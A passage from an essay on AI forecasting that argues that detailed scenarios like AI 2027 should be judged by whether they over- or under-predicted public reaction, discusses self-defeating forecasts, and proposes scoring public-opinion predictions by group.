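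Detailed scenarios, by contrast, are likely to get something wrong. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of getting them all right. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is valuable even if that future is unlikely. It is therefore fairer to judge *AI 2027* and Hobbhahn's story by whether they predicted too much or too little reaction than by how many details they got wrong.

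Some forecasters also helped cause the reaction they had underestimated. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research within a year of publishing his story, and it is now one of the organizations that will examine OpenAI's systems. Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades warning people about AI. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. If gloomy forecasts led people to act, some of the mistaken forecasts in the table may have been self-defeating.

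This also limits what Barnett could prove if his forecast came true. If the United States requires tests for deception in 2034 after ten years of lobbying, nobody will know whether it would have done so without the lobbying.

Forecasts made before an incident, about a number that pollsters will publish regardless, avoid some of these problems. In January 2026, AI Futures Project invited readers to predict that year's public opinion on AI, as well as benchmark scores and revenues. The forecasters could not have known about the attack, and their answers will soon be due for scoring. It would help to score different groups separately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did this for predictions about AI capabilities and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Dividing the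 forecasts of public opinion the same way would show whether the people most worried about AI also most underrate how worried everyone else will become.
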